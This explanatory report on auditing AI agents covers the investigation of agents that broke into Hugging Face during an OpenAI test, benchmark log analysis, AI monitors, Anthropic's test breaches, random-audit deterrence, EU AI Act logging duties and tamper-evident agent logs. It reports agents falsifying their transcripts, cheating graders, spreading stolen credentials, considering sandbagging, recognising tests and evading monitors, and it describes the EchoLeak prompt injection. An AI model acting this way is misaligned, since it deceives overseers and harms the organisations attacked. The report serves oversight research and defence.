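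Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts created a further risk, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. A second model from another company could have checked a sample of the transcripts, although safety filters might have blocked it, as they blocked Hugging Face's first attempts. OpenAI had to switch off its own filters before the investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol properly.

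They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but could not have done the work in six days. Spot checks were hard because short extracts from a transcript made little sense out of context. The best-supported findings are therefore those that do not depend on a summary, such as the 100 messages they traced back to individual actions.

### The terms of the investigation

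OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from their report. It also asked them to add a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the published report paraphrases many of the more than one hundred extracts in the private version. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. A company with this much control over an investigation of itself could influence the findings without editing the conclusions.

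METR's own report contains the most serious criticism. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this awareness affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. Readers cannot tell which decisions were affected.

They replied that they stood by their claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and that OpenAI had answered their questions openly and invited them back twice when they found the data incomplete. The first two visits covered only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR took no payment beyond free use of the model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing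 else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The second invitation back is good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to limit what the investigators found, at least within the agreed period. Tracing the 100 messages also tested whether OpenAI had left out relevant transcripts, though OpenAI had supplied the messages too. Neither is evidence about May and June, when staff received the early warnings. The public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

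Outsiders have scrutinised the forensic evidence less than the agents' behaviour. In July, noze noted that Hugging Face's timeline was the victim's own account and that nobody independent had confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues did not try to confirm it, and relied on the two companies for some of the technical details of the break-in.

### Falsified records

Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Every case they found was a small test and easy to recognize. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledged that a successful attempt might leave nothing to find.

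OpenAI's report, published at about the same time, appears to contradict this. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published, and neither report explains the difference.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only that no agent had changed a log entry after the system wrote it. On this reading, some entries were false from the start and could have misled anyone who relied on them.

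Another possibility is that OpenAI's graders and monitors read different records from the ones METR received, though Wijk and colleagues thought their transcripts were the kind a scorer would have used. OpenAI may also have been describing different runs, because the statement appears in a passage about both training and tests. ExploitGym's graders did not read transcripts, so falsifying a transcript could not have changed a score.

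The first explanation seems the most likely, because it does not require a factual mistake by either side. If it is correct, OpenAI's statement is much less reassuring than it sounds. The company could settle the matter by comparing the 96 transcripts with records made outside the agents' control and publishing the result.

According to both reports, the agents targeted the automated scorer and showed little or no sign of trying to deceive people. At least a fifth of the agents expressed an interest in altering their transcripts, and an earlier count using a broader definition found about half. These agents cheated even though they expected someone to read their transcripts, and that expectation led some of them to alter the transcripts. Most stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning, which they did not seem interested in falsifying. The falsified entries would have been much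 harder to spot from the list of actions alone.

### Thirty minutes to notify

OpenAI's main remedy for slow detection is to have automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions as the agents work. The company is extending this to training and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

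According to OpenAI, this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is consistent with the dates, since agents reached the internet three days before the break-in and set up the message board later the same day. But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has published a test of it. OpenAI also has not said how often the monitors raise false alarms. Too many false alarms would overwhelm the staff, as happened at Cloudflare.

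Paging staff earlier would also have helped only if they had acted on it. On 27 June they received an alert, investigated it, found the message board and let the test continue. The new rule is an improvement because staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it, and must pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

Even an hour's delay can give stolen credentials time to spread. On 11 July an agent read secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and the stolen credentials were on the message board by 05:04. If the monitors had first noticed the attack when the agent read the secrets, a notification 30 minutes later, at 05:08, would have arrived four minutes after the credentials reached hundreds of other agents. A pause an hour after the theft, at 05:38, would still have come ten and a half hours before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers.

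## Reading the transcripts of AI agents

ExploitGym's graders checked whether an agent had submitted the right flag, but not how the agent had obtained it. Most tests of AI agents work this way. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, each with an automatic check, and an agent's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. Companies use these scores to decide which agents to release and where to use them.

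An evaluator can learn from a transcript what an agent did to get its score. An agent that fails to book a flight scores zero whether it stops and reports that it could not find a suitable ticket or buys the wrong ticket with the wrong credit card. An agent that repairs a faulty program gets full marks even if it found the finished repair in the project's history and copied it. A large test produces far more transcripts than anyone can read, so evaluators have begun to search them with AI models.

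### Why a score is not enough

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that anyone who relies on an agent's score assumes that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will do the work safely. They read hundreds of logs and the reports of several testing organizations, and found cases in which each assumption failed.

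Some scores were too high because agents that were supposed to research questions on the web took the answers from published copies of the benchmark they found there, and others altered the code that graded them. Scores could also be too low. A scoring error on one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent, and evaluators often raised results by more than 10 percent by adding tools missing from the test environment.

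Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to usefulness. METR found that maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions. Scores can also miss safety problems. OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

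Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow a written policy on refunds and cancellations. The researchers examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how often each completed the same task five times out of five.

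The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the stronger agents did worse than the weaker ones, because that pattern suggests a broken task. AI models then compared the logs with the airline's policy and the official answer, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

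Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The agents had passed an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained, so the 25 faulty tasks had added only 0.4 passes to the average. A reader of the original scores would have blamed the agents for failing tasks that almost none of them could pass reliably.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that compared only their scores would not have seen this difference.

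### Objections to log analysis

One objection is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead of reading logs. Kirgis and colleagues agree in theory but doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task. The τ-Bench case supports both positions. Once somebody has listed the 25 faulty tasks, a designer can repair them, and nobody needs to read logs to find them again. But the tasks had been in public use for some time, and evaluators were still reporting scores on them.

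Evaluators need to know how an agent succeeded because they use the test to predict what it will do elsewhere. An agent that repaired a program by copying the fix from the project's history will have nothing to copy when the fault is new. Some argue that a success should count however the agent achieved it, and an employer may not care how a program was repaired.

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that AI models have to do most of the reading, and they make mistakes too. If nobody can trust a score without checking the log, it is unclear why anyone should trust an AI reader without checking its work. Reading long transcripts several times is also expensive, and an evaluator could spend the money on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that searching a transcript for one kind of behaviour is much easier than carrying out thousands of steps correctly, so a model that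 is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. They also think a close reading of a few logs is worth more than additional runs. They claim that log analysis is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

### What 21,730 runs contained

The largest of these exercises, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), came a few months earlier. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, were published.

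The researchers searched the logs with Docent, a program that uses an AI model to apply a written question to each transcript. They began with simple questions, such as whether the agent had followed its instructions, then refined each one, usually into a series of yes-or-no steps. They used GPT-5 to apply the finished questions to 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

In the simulated airline, the search found an agent that charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, agents found the official answer online in eight cases. In some cases the agent noticed the answer but continued without using it, so a search for visits to the benchmark's page would have wrongly flagged these as cheating.

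The researchers also found a serious mistake in their own experiment. They had used an agent program from τ-Bench's official collection that gave the model a few worked examples before each task, and Docent's analysis showed that these examples came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on these runs, and they removed the results from their comparison. The scores alone would probably not have aroused suspicion, since a leaked answer makes an agent look more capable.

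Errors in a transcript do not always explain why a run failed. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the search found a failed tool call in 98 percent of the unsuccessful runs, but also in every successful run. On AssistantBench, crashed browsers and similar obstacles are a more plausible explanation for failure, because they affected 56 percent of the unsuccessful runs and 2 percent of the successful ones.

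Even then, the researchers could not tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the crash or made another mistake a few steps later. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and run the rest again. They did not have the resources for this form of replay.

Some logs may name the wrong model. Together AI, which runs models for others, replaced its copy of DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released, but kept the old name.

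### How accurate AI readers are

Kirgis and colleagues measured the mistakes of AI readers by comparing the AI verdicts on the 50 τ-Bench tasks with their own and with those of a team at Amazon that had reviewed the same tasks by hand.

| Reader | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Faulty tasks missed | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 2 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 1 | 9 |
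| Amazon's team | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The AI readers missed fewer faulty tasks than the people at Amazon did, but raised two to three times as many false alarms. Counting only the tasks that both models flagged would still have left at least six false alarms, because there were 29 such tasks and GPT-5 found only 23 of the faulty ones.

These figures are measured against the researchers' own verdicts, which may not all be correct. The researchers made their list after seeing an initial set of AI verdicts, which could have influenced them. Amazon's team agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40, so the model disagreed with the researchers on only one more task than the people at Amazon did. Whether a customer's request was ambiguous is a matter of judgement, so some of the "errors" in the table may be reasonable differences of opinion.

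Kapoor and colleagues got fewer false alarms. They checked 116 transcripts from three benchmarks by hand and confirmed between 87 and 100 percent of the AI reader's flags, depending on the question. Their questions were more factual, such as whether an agent had checked its results before submitting them. They did not measure how many cases the AI reader had missed, because that would have meant searching long transcripts in which it had found nothing. It could therefore have missed many cases even though most of its flags were confirmed.

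Simple word searches miss cases too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluators who wanted to know why agents were doing unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. They suspected that the agents were refusing some steps, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but when the evaluators read transcripts themselves, they saw that different models refused in different words and that some clear refusals contained none of the three phrases.

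The guide recommends reading some transcripts by hand before writing any automatic search, and choosing ones that seem likely to reveal a problem. Good candidates include successes that took suspiciously few steps, and runs in which an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. An evaluator who picks transcripts this way can find a rare problem sooner than by random sampling, but cannot use the result to estimate how common the problem is.

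Deliberate misconduct is harder to find in a transcript because the agent may try to look innocent. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested two versions of an AI auditor. One examined everything, and the other used a preliminary check, called a gate, to decide when to call a model that needs more compute. The tests covered two simulated multi-agent systems, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. Both versions caught every attack at the moment of the harmful action and raised no false alarms. The gate reduced the number of tokens by more than 80 percent.

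Twenty attacks are too few to establish a low miss rate, and the auditor did worse in the paper's main tests under a stricter count that dropped one criterion for a detection. On that count, the full version caught 61.7 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe ones. The gated version caught 63.0 percent and wrongly flagged 4.4 percent.

These rates also depend on the monitoring model's capability and the transcript's length. METR gave agents a secret second task alongside an ordinary one and asked another model to spot it. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was compared with the agent, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An operator who saves money by using a small model to watch a large one should therefore expect to miss more. *Classifier context rot* reports that AI monitors perform worse as transcripts get longer. This weakens the argument that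 reading is easier than acting, at least for transcripts of several million tokens like those in the Hugging Face case.

AI readers are useful despite these limitations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of cheating that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning revealed. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model cheats at all can confirm a handful of flagged cases by reading them. Showing that a model never cheats is much harder, because it depends on how many cases the AI reader missed, which most studies do not count. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty when their AI analysts left out data without saying so.

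### The people who read the flags

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies have AI monitors review transcripts of the agents they use internally and flag suspicious activity. People then usually examine what the monitors flag and decide what to do. "Offline" means the review happens after the agent has acted.

Reviewers' workload depends mainly on the number of false alarms. Suppose a company produces 10,000 transcripts a week, ten of which contain serious misconduct, and its monitor performs like the full auditor above under the stricter count. The monitor flags about six of the ten, along with about 739 harmless transcripts. If each takes half an hour to review, the 745 flagged transcripts take about 373 hours, which is full-time work for more than nine people. With the gated auditor's lower rate of false alarms, the monitor flags 446 transcripts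 and the company needs between five and six reviewers. In both cases, reviewers never see about four of the ten transcripts that contain serious misconduct.

The company can reduce the work by flagging fewer transcripts, but it will then miss more problems. It can also hurry its reviewers. Software companies already have some experience of this, because AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code people are supposed to check.

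### When the work doubles

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

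The company reached that point in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI tools, and the number kept rising as they gained experience. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The new pull requests were also larger, so the developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. If reviewers spent the same total time as before, the time per pull request halved, and the time per line of code fell by more than half. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved pull requests without comment.

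He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the researchers are confident that AI raised output, but not by how much. The pressure on reviewers is easier to establish because it results from the number of pull requests, whatever caused the increase.

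The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects of 224 organizations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed over the period. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. But this difference disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people were responsible for much of the gap.

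Contributors the study calls "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their joint work approved faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for work by people alone.

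People seem to take longer to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests would need more than twice the time to give each one the same attention.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

The revert rate, the share of changes that developers at He's company later reversed, stayed flat despite the pressure on reviewers, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. This is evidence against the fear that AI-written code would soon break things everywhere. If the new code had caused many more obvious failures per change, developers would probably have reversed a larger share of it.

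It is much weaker evidence that reviewers were still doing their job, because a revert requires someone to notice the defect first. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a defect:

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that reviewers catch | 60 | 20 |
| Defects that reach the program | 40 | 80 |
| Share that somebody later notices and reverses | One half | One quarter |
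| Reverts | 20 | 20 |
| Defects that stay in the program | 20 | 60 |

The number of reverts is the same in both columns, but three times as many defects remain after the hurried review. People who have read less of the code may well notice fewer of its faults, so the two changes could plausibly happen together. The figures in the table are invented, though, and a flat revert rate is also consistent with other explanations: AI tools may write code with fewer defects, or automated reviewers may catch as many as people did.

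Results also depend on how researchers count reverts. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a different study, counted a change as reverted only if a later pull request within 30 days had "revert" in its title and referred to the original. That definition is easy to apply to thousands of projects, but it misses faulty lines that a programmer rewrites without a formal revert, as well as security flaws found after the 30 days, such as the xz backdoor, which would have counted as a successful change during that period.

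A steady revert rate also means more reverts when there are more changes. If developers reverse 2 percent of their changes and double their output from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, reverts rise from 20 to 40, and users experience twice as many failures.

A company could test its reviewers by planting known defects in a sample of harmless changes and counting how many they find. The same test would work for people who review flagged transcripts. It would take some of the reviewers' time, but unlike a revert rate or a count of approvals, it measures whether they are reading.

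### The delay at Anthropic

Harm outside a test can go unnoticed when nobody reads the transcripts. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months therefore passed between the first of these evaluations and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have known about a breach sooner.

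Misconfigured tests are especially likely to cause long delays in noticing a problem. An evaluator who believes the agent is attacking a simulated company has no reason to be alarmed by a successful attack in the transcript, because the test is supposed to measure success. The score would also look normal. The evaluator has to check which systems the agent attacked as well as what it did.

Anthropic announced its response on 31 August. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company paused high-risk evaluations and training environments, strengthened test isolation and expanded transcript monitoring. It also introduced automatic classifiers that block suspected escape attempts or unexpected internet use while an agent is running, and asked evaluators to verify network limits before every run.

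The last of these, a test that tries to reach an outside address and should fail, is the easiest and would probably have helped the most here. It takes a few seconds and does not require anyone to interpret an agent's behaviour. Reading more transcripts would shorten the time it takes to discover a breach, while the classifiers could prevent one if they detect it in time.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents and now attributes them partly to two failures in its models' behaviour. To study how such behaviour arises, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. A month after the disclosure, the company had the transcripts but was still working out why its agents had acted as they did.

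### Can random audits deter an agent?

Inspectors who cannot check everything, such as tax authorities, usually check at random, hoping the risk of being caught will deter people from breaking the rules. Whether this could work for AI agents depends on what information the agents have and what they can hide.

Economists analyse this as an inspection game. In a simple version, an agent gains G by breaking a rule and loses L if the auditor catches it. The auditor reads a fraction p of transcripts and recognizes a violation in those with probability d. Breaking the rule does not pay if:

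p × d × L > G

If the auditor reads 5 percent of transcripts and recognizes 60 percent of the violations in them, the chance of catching any one violation is 3 percent. To deter the agent, the loss from being caught then has to be more than 33 times the gain from the violation. If the agent can also remove the evidence nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 0.3 percent and the loss has to be more than 333 times the gain.

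This calculation assumes that the agent cannot find out which runs the auditor will read. An agent that can find out will behave well in those runs and break the rule in the other 95 percent, where no penalty, however large, will deter it because it has no risk of being caught. *Blindfold* (2026) reports a proof by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden that, in their model, random oversight deters an agent that maximizes its own expected benefit only if the agent cannot learn of the oversight before it acts.

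A leak also makes the audit useless for estimating how many violations occurred. An auditor who reads 5 percent of runs and finds three violations can estimate that there were about 60 in total. If the agent knew which runs would be read and behaved in those, the auditor would find none and estimate zero, however many there were. *Blindfold* therefore requires the operator to keep the random draw secret until the agent has committed to an action.

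An operator can wait until a run is over to draw the transcripts for review, so the agent cannot know during the run whether its transcript will be chosen. It is harder to stop an agent from guessing that it is in a test, where observation is more likely. Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in one benchmark of harmful requests revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, cites 20 test runs of Google's Gemini, in 12 of which the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being tested. It also reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was observing it.

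An auditor's chance of recognizing a violation depends on evidence that the agent cannot alter. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model based on the attack on Hugging Face. In the model, an agent attacks only if the prospect of reaching its target outweighs the risk it perceives. That risk is real only if the auditor checks results against evidence that the agent did not supply. Otherwise, a falsified transcript of the kind found after the attack would pass the audit.

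The model does not include learning, and its developers acknowledge that this matters. Agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk, so the possibility of an audit would deter them less and less. For audits to keep deterring attacks, some would have to catch an attacker, and the other agents would have to know about it.

No one has tested whether today's agents respond to penalties as these models assume, and it is not obvious what an agent loses when an auditor catches it. *Deviant Machines* found nothing in the incident record that corresponds to deterrence in the ordinary sense, where offenders hold back because they expect punishment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected someone to read their transcripts, and some responded by falsifying them.

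Penalizing a model in training for behaviour that auditors find may teach it to avoid detection. For example, a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may stop writing it down but continue to act in the same way. *Deviant Machines* suggests keeping the signals used for punishment separate from those used for monitoring. The developer then has to leave some evidence of misconduct unpunished so that auditors can keep relying on it.

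## Logging duties in law and designs for agent logs

An auditor can examine an agent's conduct only if someone recorded it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires such records for some systems. The Act leaves most details of the logs open. Researchers have proposed several designs that would make an agent's log harder to falsify.

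### What the AI Act requires

The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider, which develops the system, follow its performance after selling it, and help the deployer, which uses it, monitor its operation.

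The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and some kinds of police work. The second is AI that forms part of products, such as medical devices, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Many agents belong to neither group. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays a company's invoices or repairs its software probably isn't, however much damage it could do.

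For most high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves the choice of log entries to the provider. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. These systems must be able to record at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
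- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the last item records who they were. Because the third item covers only matches, an investigator could use this minimum log to count how often the system picked out the wrong person, but not how often it missed someone in the database. Recording every face would fill that gap, but it would also create a permanent file on everyone who walked past the camera.

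Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer whose system runs on the supplier's servers may have very few to keep.

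Six months would have been too short for investigating the false certificates that Cloudflare overlooked or the long preparation of the xz backdoor.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the updated *Article 12* and *Article 19*. The delay is sixteen months for Annex III systems and a year for Annex I systems. Du and Chen describe the obligation as already in force, but although the Act is in force, these duties do not yet apply.

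### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence, so a provider could apparently comply with an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. The Orange Book was stricter in the 1980s, when it required products from class C2 upward to protect their audit trails from alteration. Article 12 also does not require synchronized clocks or a common format, so investigators who combine logs from several companies may face the same work that regulators faced after the flash crash.

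The Act also sets no deadline for reading the logs. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor how a system operates, but they can do this without reading the logs, for example by checking the system's results. A company could keep complete logs for six months and open them only after an accident.

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting one on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. A separate proposal for agents is at a much earlier stage. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the draft describes a log format with a hash chain and optional digital signatures, but it has no Merkle trees, no way to disclose single entries while keeping the rest private,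 and no tests.

### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) worked from the possible causes of an incident to the records that would reveal each one. They divided the causes into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data or system prompt; its circumstances, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and errors in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a message or misunderstanding a request.

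Their example of the problem is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's e-mail. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices explained what could happen. But outsiders could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need the e-mail as the assistant received it, the prompts passed between its parts, its written reasoning and its answers. They would also need Microsoft's record of changes to its defences to judge whether the repair was adequate.

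Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep three kinds of record. The first is a log of all inputs and outputs for the model and each program around it. For example, an agent may fail to repair a fault because the program that passes it error messages truncated some of them, and the model's own log would not show the missing text. The second is documentation of the system, including a list of changes for each version. The third is a record of the agent's tools: what each one could do, how the agent got access to it, which errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping agent's basket.

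Agent logs are meant to provide auditability, the ability of authorized people to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Usually no single company can achieve this, because the developer has to build the logging, while the company using the agent has to protect the log and decide which entries should raise an alarm. If agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the program that coordinates them has to make their logs compatible. The people an agent acts for also need a readable list of its actions, so that they can check its work without approving every step.

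### One entry for one payment

Suppose a company's agent pays an invoice for €1,840. The entry below combines these recommendations with the fields in Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Example | Who should write it | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 20618; 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Logging program | Where the entry belongs, and whether one is missing before it |
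| Agent | Invoice agent 3, with the hash of its manifest | Program that starts the agent | Which model, prompt and tools were in use |
| Instruction | "Pay the invoices due this week", from employee 27 | Program that receives requests | What someone asked the agent to do |
| Delegation | None | Program that coordinates the agents | Whether another agent passed the task on |
| Documents read | Invoice 4471 and the supplier's file, with hashes and stored copies | Program that fetches documents | What the agent had in front of it |
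| Proposed action | Pay €1,840 to the account ending 3308 | Program that receives tool calls | What the agent tried to do |
| Rule check | Allowed by rules version 12, with approval | Program that applies the rules | Which limits were in force |
| Approval | Employee 31 at 09:13:40, signed for this amount and account | Approval system | Who agreed, and to what |
| Executed action | Pay €1,840 to the account ending 3308 | Payment service | What the service did |
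| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Payment service | Whether the payment went through |
| Previous hash | Hash of entry 20617 | Logging program | Whether someone has altered an earlier entry |

Now suppose the supplier complains that it has not been paid and says its account number ends in 5120. The proposed action, the approval and the executed action all show 3308, so the mistake happened before the agent made its request. The investigator then compares the stored invoice, which shows 3308, with the supplier's file, which shows 5120. The difference suggests that someone sent a false invoice and that neither the agent nor employee 31 checked it against the file.

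If the agent had proposed 5120 and the service had paid 3308, the investigator would look for a fault or an intruder between the agent and the service. If the log had only a single "payment" field, the investigator could not tell these cases apart.

The entry does not contain the agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, written reasoning differs between models and versions, can expose private or proprietary information, and may be something a supplier's contract forbids logging. However, the reasoning was the main evidence for why agents attacked Hugging Face. In the invoice case, it might show whether the agent noticed the difference between the two account numbers and ignored it. An operator could store the reasoning separately and delete it sooner than the entry.

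### Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It intercepts each tool call, writes an entry and adds the entry to a hash chain. After every hundred entries or so, a period that Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch, it builds a Merkle tree. With M for the tree's root and R for the value to publish, epoch t gives:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

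The recorder publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. This serves the same purpose as Surety's weekly newspaper advertisement, but can happen every few minutes. Because each published value includes the one before, a reader can also detect a missing epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, without a blockchain. Publication becomes useful when two companies are in dispute and did not agree beforehand on who would keep the record.

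In tests on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 actions, the recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an action, compared with 20 for a plain log. But every hundredth action closed an epoch, which took about 30 milliseconds, so recording 100,000 actions would take about 35 seconds. Each entry needed 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing values for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. If the system took one action a second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last hundred seconds of entries before the next publication.

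The researchers also tested edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding the Merkle tree exposed those changes too. When the researchers created two conflicting histories, each passed every check on its own, and only the published values revealed the conflict.

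In another test, the researchers planted a failure and asked which safety rule had checked the agent's action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's separate fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers had written both the failure and the question, and a mature commercial logging system might have done better than their plain log. They used real agent records only to measure speed and storage, and those records contained only 38 actions.

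The design assumes that no action bypasses the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They have not built this, and it would make a bypass harder but still possible.

### A ledger that loses entries

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that divides work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. If the person does not answer, the system treats this as a refusal and attributes it to nobody, so the log does not show a decision that no one made.

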